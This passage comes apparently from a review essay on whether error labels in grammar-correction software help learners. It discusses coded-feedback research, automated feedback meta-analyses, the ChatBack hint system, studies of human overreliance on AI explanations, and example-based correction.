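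The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Half of the cases were written by a doctor and half were real patient messages, and 66% of the doctor's cases contained hazards, compared with 6% of the patient messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would score about 83%. Some of the actual probe's success may therefore reflect differences in writing unrelated to medical danger.

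The results on interventions don't depend on the size of the gap. They mean that a developer of correction software might find a clear signal of an agreement error inside a network and still be unable to make the network correct the verb by strengthening that signal. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. Peng and colleagues had success reading internal values and acting outside the network, in their case by choosing better examples for the prompt. Similarly, if a probe detected an agreement error in the learner's sentence where Seq2Edits left "give" unchanged, a correction program could ask the writer to check the verb.

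## What labels do for the people who read them

Most people who use a correction program will never look inside its network. A writer sees "dream" changed to "dreams", perhaps with the label "subject-verb agreement", and decides what to do about it. The label could help her in four ways, and each needs a different test.

| Possible benefit | A test of it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the correction | Can she explain what was wrong with "he still dream"? |
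| Deciding whether to accept it | With labels, does she accept more of the right edits and fewer of the wrong ones? |
| Learning the rule | Does she get agreement right in a new text some weeks later? |
| Predicting the program's next error | Can she pick out the new sentences that the program will get wrong? |

A label can bring one of these benefits without the others. For example, a writer might understand the label "subject-verb agreement" and accept a wrong edit because of it.

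Researchers have studied learning far more than the other effects of labels, because language teachers have argued about correction for decades. The same researchers have tested understanding indirectly, by asking students to fix errors that a teacher has marked. The best-known experiments on whether people accept or reject AI advice used tasks other than grammar. The closest tests of predicting a program's errors, including work by Mayne and colleagues, used other language models as observers.

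### Error codes in language teaching

Teachers used labels long before software did. A teacher writes "WW" above a wrong word or "Art" above a faulty article, and the student works out the correction. Researchers call this coded feedback. In direct feedback, the teacher writes the correct form, and in uncoded feedback she only underlines or circles the error.

In *Error Feedback in L2 Writing Classes*, Ferris and Roberts (2001) tested whether marking errors with codes helps students more than underlining them. They had 72 university students of English edit their own texts. One group had five kinds of error marked with codes, another had the same kinds underlined, and a third had no marks. Both groups with marks did significantly better than the group without, but there was no significant difference between codes and underlining. Most of the help seems to have come from being shown where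 the errors were, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' correction network.

Later studies found better results for codes. *The Effects of Coded Corrective Feedback on Students' Writing Performance* (Chow and Soo, 2025) covers 20 studies from 2012 to 2022. Ten of them compared codes with marks that showed only where the errors were. Codes did better in eight, and the other two found no significant difference.

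The studies behind that score were small. One compared two groups of ten students, and another compared two groups of 15. With 27 students in each group, which is near the middle of the range, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least three-quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much students' scores vary). If codes had a true advantage of half a standard deviation, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about four times in ten, so eight successes out of ten is surprisingly many. Codes may have a very large effect, some researchers may have found no difference and never published, or some of the eight advantages may not have been statistically significant.

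The designs of individual studies raise further doubts. In one Indonesian study, the same 53 students revised a first essay with codes and a second essay without them, so any difference between the two essays could affect the result. That study and the one with ten students per group also compared drafts with their revisions. This can show that codes help students correct sentences they have already written, but not that students will avoid the same errors in later writing.

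Five of the studies in Chow and Soo's table compared codes with full corrections, and they disagree:

| Country and target | Students with codes | Students with corrections | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan, past tense and articles | 15 | 15 | Codes, but not a week later |
| Iraq, general accuracy | 36 | 36 | Codes, also two weeks later |
| Iran, conditional sentences | 30 | 30 | Codes, also two weeks later |
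| South Korea, past counterfactuals ("if I had known") | 15 | 12 | Corrections |
| Iran, general grammar | 39 | 30 | Corrections |

Only seven of the 20 studies tested students again after a delay, and none waited longer than a month.

### When the answer is already there

A classroom code marks an error without giving the correction. A student who sees "SVA" (subject-verb agreement) above "dream" still has to find the subject, notice that it is singular and write "dreams". Advocates of codes expect this effort to help her remember the rule. A labelled edit shows her "dreams" straight away, so she can accept it without doing any of that work. Labelled edits therefore may not share the advantage that codes have over underlining, because that advantage may depend on withholding the answer.

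The closest classroom equivalent to a labelled edit is a correction with an explanation of the rule. Researchers call the explanation "metalinguistic" because it is information about the language. Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023) combined the results of 52 studies in a Bayesian meta-analysis, which gives a range of credible values for the average effect. *Effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback on non-grammatical accuracy* (Karim, 2024) reports that, in their results, corrections with metalinguistic information had the largest effect, but the common types of feedback were almost equally effective.

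This is mildly encouraging for labelled edits, but the explanations in such studies can be much fuller than a label, which only names the rule.

Hsu made a more direct comparison using two commercial programs. Grammarly gave learners corrections with explanations, and Ginger gave them only corrections. Hsu randomly assigned three groups to Grammarly, Ginger or neither, and all three received a teacher's comments on content. The learners wrote four texts, the first as a baseline and the last as a delayed test. Both programs reduced grammatical errors, so learners evidently could benefit from corrections without explanations. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, though, because the programs may also differ in which errors they find and how often their corrections are right.

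The type of error may matter more than the type of feedback. Hsu found the clearest improvement in errors governed by rules. Brown and colleagues likewise concluded that feedback works better for rules, such as the regular past tense, than for items learned case by case, such as articles and prepositions. If so, VERB:SVA should be more useful to a learner than PREP, because subject-verb agreement is one rule that covers thousands of verbs. A learner who sees PREP and looks up prepositions still has to learn which one each verb takes, such as "of" in "dream of becoming".

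A label may add nothing for some errors. Karim studied word choice, spelling, capitals and punctuation in the writing of 53 adults learning English in Canada. One group saw corrections, another saw underlining with written clues about the errors, a third saw only underlining, and a fourth had no feedback. Karim reports that the revised texts improved significantly in the groups that saw corrections or plain underlining, but not in the group that saw clues. Each group had only 12 to 14 people, so this doesn't show that clues are harmful. But they might be unnecessary, because a learner who finds "lerning" underlined can probably guess that the problem is the spelling, and the label SPELL would not tell her where the missing letter goes.

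Labels also made little difference to how teachers rated the model-written comments in Coyne and colleagues' experiment.

### From exercises to new writing

In *The effect of two forms of computer-automated metalinguistic corrective feedback*, Gao and Ma (2019) tested whether explanations from a program improve later writing. Their 117 participants were first-year students at a Chinese university who had learned the English past tense at school but still made mistakes with it.

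Three of the four groups did a computer drill of 24 faulty sentences, half of them with a tense error, such as "The UK lags behind the US" in a sentence about the past. Students had to find the wrong word and type the right one. One group then spent 12 minutes reading explanations of the tense errors they had failed to correct. Each explanation included the rule, a correct example and a typical mistake. A second group saw the same explanations with the corrections, and a third played an online game instead. All three then did a second drill with new sentences. The fourth group did no drills.

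Every student also wrote three short descriptions of charts: one before the drills, one straight after them and one two weeks later. The table shows how often students used the past tense correctly where they needed it.

| Group | First drill | Second drill | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 60% | 77% | 56% | 58% | 68% |
| Explanations and corrections | 63% | 76% | 42% | 48% | 60% |
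| Drills without feedback | 59% | 58% | 42% | 59% | 62% |
| No drills | – | – | 61% | 64% | 58% |

In the second drill, both groups that received explanations clearly outperformed the group that had played the game. Seeing corrections alongside the explanations made no detectable difference. The advantage disappeared in the written texts. The group without feedback improved most from the first text to the third, by 20 percentage points, but Gao and Ma found no significant effect of group on improvement.

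So the students could apply the rule when a drill had them look for errors, but this didn't measurably help when they were thinking about a chart. Gao and Ma suggest that people who already know a rule improve slowly, through practice that makes it automatic, and a single 12-minute session is a weak test of that process. Students' progress also varied so much that an experiment of this size would probably have missed a difference of less than about 20 points. The result is stronger evidence that success in drills poorly predicts success in writing than that explanations never help.

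The earlier research that Gao and Ma reviewed shows a similar pattern. Among studies of explanations given without corrections, 12 of the 13 that used tightly controlled answers found a benefit, but seven of the 12 that used free writing found none. Similarly, in Karim's study, which gave feedback on three separate texts, no group made significantly fewer errors of spelling, word choice or punctuation in new writing.

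None of these experiments had the comparison group needed to show how much a label adds to a correction's effect on later writing. Gao and Ma had no group that saw corrections without explanations, and Karim's clues came without corrections. A suitable test would give two groups the same edits from the same program, label the edits for only one group, and have both write without the program several weeks later.

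The most recent overview of automated feedback in general is the meta-analysis *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), which covers 33 studies of school and university students. For surface features such as grammar and spelling, the average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations on the first tests after the feedback but −0.02 on later tests. For structure, content and coherence, it was 0.31 on the first tests and 0.54 on later ones.

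The near-zero figure for grammar fits the pattern in Gao and Ma's experiment, since students can fix what a program points out and make the same mistake later. People writing in a second language gained more in grammar and spelling (0.77), but that estimate was only borderline statistically significant. Grammarly had a significant effect and ChatGPT didn't, but the difference between tools was not significant, so the result is no reason to prefer either. The studies date from 2011 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about the language models of 2026.

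### Turning labels into hints

Seeing a correction saves the reader the effort of working it out, but a program can restore that effort by withholding the answer. *ChatBack* (Liang, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) used automatic labels to do this in a chatbot that talked about travel in English with native speakers of Mandarin. When a user made a mistake, one model corrected the sentence and a program based on ERRANT labelled the edit. If the label was one of five common types, such as VERB:SVA, the system used it to select a prewritten hint.

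For a wrong "are" after "He", the first hint was a question about which verb form the user should have chosen. If she got it wrong, she got a second hint about subject-verb agreement and the subject "He". If she failed again, the program gave her "is". Some users received these hints from the chatbot itself and others in a separate window. A third group saw the correction in the window immediately, with no hint.

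Of the 175 people who finished, 120 had made at least one of the targeted errors. Among those who used the window, people with hints felt more confident about their grammar than people who only saw corrections. People were more frustrated by hints from the chatbot than by the same hints in the window. Users with a wide vocabulary found the hints more annoying than plain corrections, perhaps because they already knew the rules.

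These results concern opinions, and Liang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's grammar improved. They asked ten survey questions and tested the answers to each separately. If the questions were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 40%. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but a single difference in confidence is still weak evidence. The most favourable results came from a very small subgroup, serious learners with a small vocabulary.

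The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of extra practice, because users with hints also had two chances to correct themselves. Liang and colleagues cite Gao and Ma for the idea that explanations without corrections may improve long-term results in writing, although Gao and Ma found no such improvement.

The design can also undermine trust when the correction model is wrong. The model's precision on test conversations was 56%, though Liang and colleagues rightly point out that some of the other 44% of its corrections would be acceptable alternatives. When the model flags a correct verb, the learner gets a hint to look for a mistake that isn't there. If she keeps her verb, she fails twice and then sees the model's wrong correction.

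### Accepting right edits and rejecting wrong ones

How much harm a persuasive label can do depends on how often the program is wrong. The dissertation *Automated writing evaluation for formative second language assessment* compared Grammarly with human annotators on 53 student essay drafts and found that its corrections had a precision of 91%. If a student accepted every correction from a program with that precision, about one in eleven would be bad.

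Suppose that a share p of a program's edits are right. Adding labels changes the rate at which people accept right edits by a, and the rate at which they accept wrong edits by b. If one bad edit does as much harm as w good edits do good, the net benefit per edit is:

benefit = p × a − w × (1 − p) × b

If w = 2, accepting a wrong edit does twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Suppose also that labels make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any edit, right or wrong. The labels then produce a net gain equal to about 7 good edits per 100 in a program with 91% precision, but a net loss of about 3 in a program with 56% precision. Labels that made people more willing to accept right edits and less willing to accept wrong ones would be useful at any precision.

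Both patterns occur in experiments with other kinds of AI advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further.

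Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) has a more hopeful result. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations protected them from bad advice when the maze took a lot of effort to solve alone and the explanation made the advice easy to check. A larger payment for correct answers also made people less likely to follow bad advice.

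These findings conflict less than they seem to. An explanation can expose a mistake if it gives the reader an easy way to check the answer, but one that only adds detail tends to make the answer more convincing. None of the three experiments involved grammar, so applying them to edit labels takes some guesswork.

A convincing label can help a reader reject a wrong edit. For example, a program might change "Many people still dream of becoming rich" to "Many people still dreams of becoming rich" and label the edit VERB:SVA, for subject-verb agreement. A reader who knows the rule can check the edit quickly by finding the subject, "people", and seeing that it is plural. She might have rejected the edit without the label, but the label helps her find the relevant words faster.

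A beginner may know only that English verbs sometimes end in "-s". The label "subject-verb agreement" makes an edit look principled to her because it is a technical term from a program that seems better at grammar than she is. The label is meant to help readers like her, but she is less able than a more advanced reader to use it to check the edit.

A full sentence could help her more. To justify "dreams", the program would have to write something like "The subject 'people' is singular", which many beginners would recognise as false. Kim and colleagues' result on inconsistencies suggests that visible flaws like this make people more careful. The label VERB:SVA contains no false statement for her to notice, and it classifies the edit correctly, since the edit does change the verb's agreement, though in the wrong direction.

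Labels also differ in how much they help a reader check a correction. With VERB:SVA, she can compare the subject and the verb. With NOUN:NUM, she can ask how many things the writer means. PREP gives her nothing to compare, because the choice between "dream to" and "dream of" depends on usage. OTHER is even less helpful because it doesn't identify the kind of error.

### Showing similar corrections

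Examples can fill this gap. Kaneko, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability for Language Learners Using Example-Based Grammatical Error Correction*, built a corrector that shows the learner a similar faulty sentence with its correction. For the edit "dream to become" → "dream of becoming", a suitable example might be "She dreams to travel" → "She dreams of travelling". A learner would get more from this than from the label PREP, because she could see the pattern and try it on her own sentence.

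The examples also take part in the correction. As the network chooses each word, it searches its stored training examples for places where its internal values were similar, and finds the words that followed there. It then mixes two sets of probabilities:

P(word) = λ × P(word from the stored examples) + (1 − λ) × P(word from the network)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the examples. An example on the screen, unlike a label added afterwards, can therefore affect the correction, but the network's own part of the sum remains unexplained. Kaneko and colleagues report that the examples made the corrections more accurate and helped language learners decide whether to accept them.

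If the program wrongly changes "Many people still dream" to "Many people still dreams", it might show the example "He still dream of home" → "He still dreams of home". A careful reader could notice that "he" is singular and "people" is plural, but a careless one would see "still dreams" in both sentences and feel reassured. Examples, too, can make a mistake more persuasive, so it would be worth testing them separately on right and wrong edits.

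### Predicting the next mistake

People who use a corrector every day need some idea of when to doubt it. To test whether labels help with this, researchers could show two groups the same 50 edits, with labels for only one group, and then ask both groups to predict which new sentences the corrector would get wrong. None of the studies of learners described above included such a test.

Labels could help a user even if they reveal nothing about the network's workings, because she can use them to track which kinds of edit the program gets right. She might notice that its agreement edits are nearly always right but its preposition edits often aren't. Few people would bother to sort the edits themselves without labels.

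She would need a lot of edits to do this reliably. If three of the first ten preposition edits were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The developer has far more data and could put the figure next to the label, for example "preposition: 7 in 10 of these edits are right". That would also help the beginner who can't check the grammar herself, if the figure came from writing like hers.

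Even accurate figures would cover only the edits the program makes. The correction model in ChatBack had a recall of 23%, so it missed roughly three-quarters of the annotators' corrections in the test conversations, and missed errors get no label. A learner who sees three agreement corrections may conclude that the program has fixed all her agreement errors, when a fourth is still in her text.
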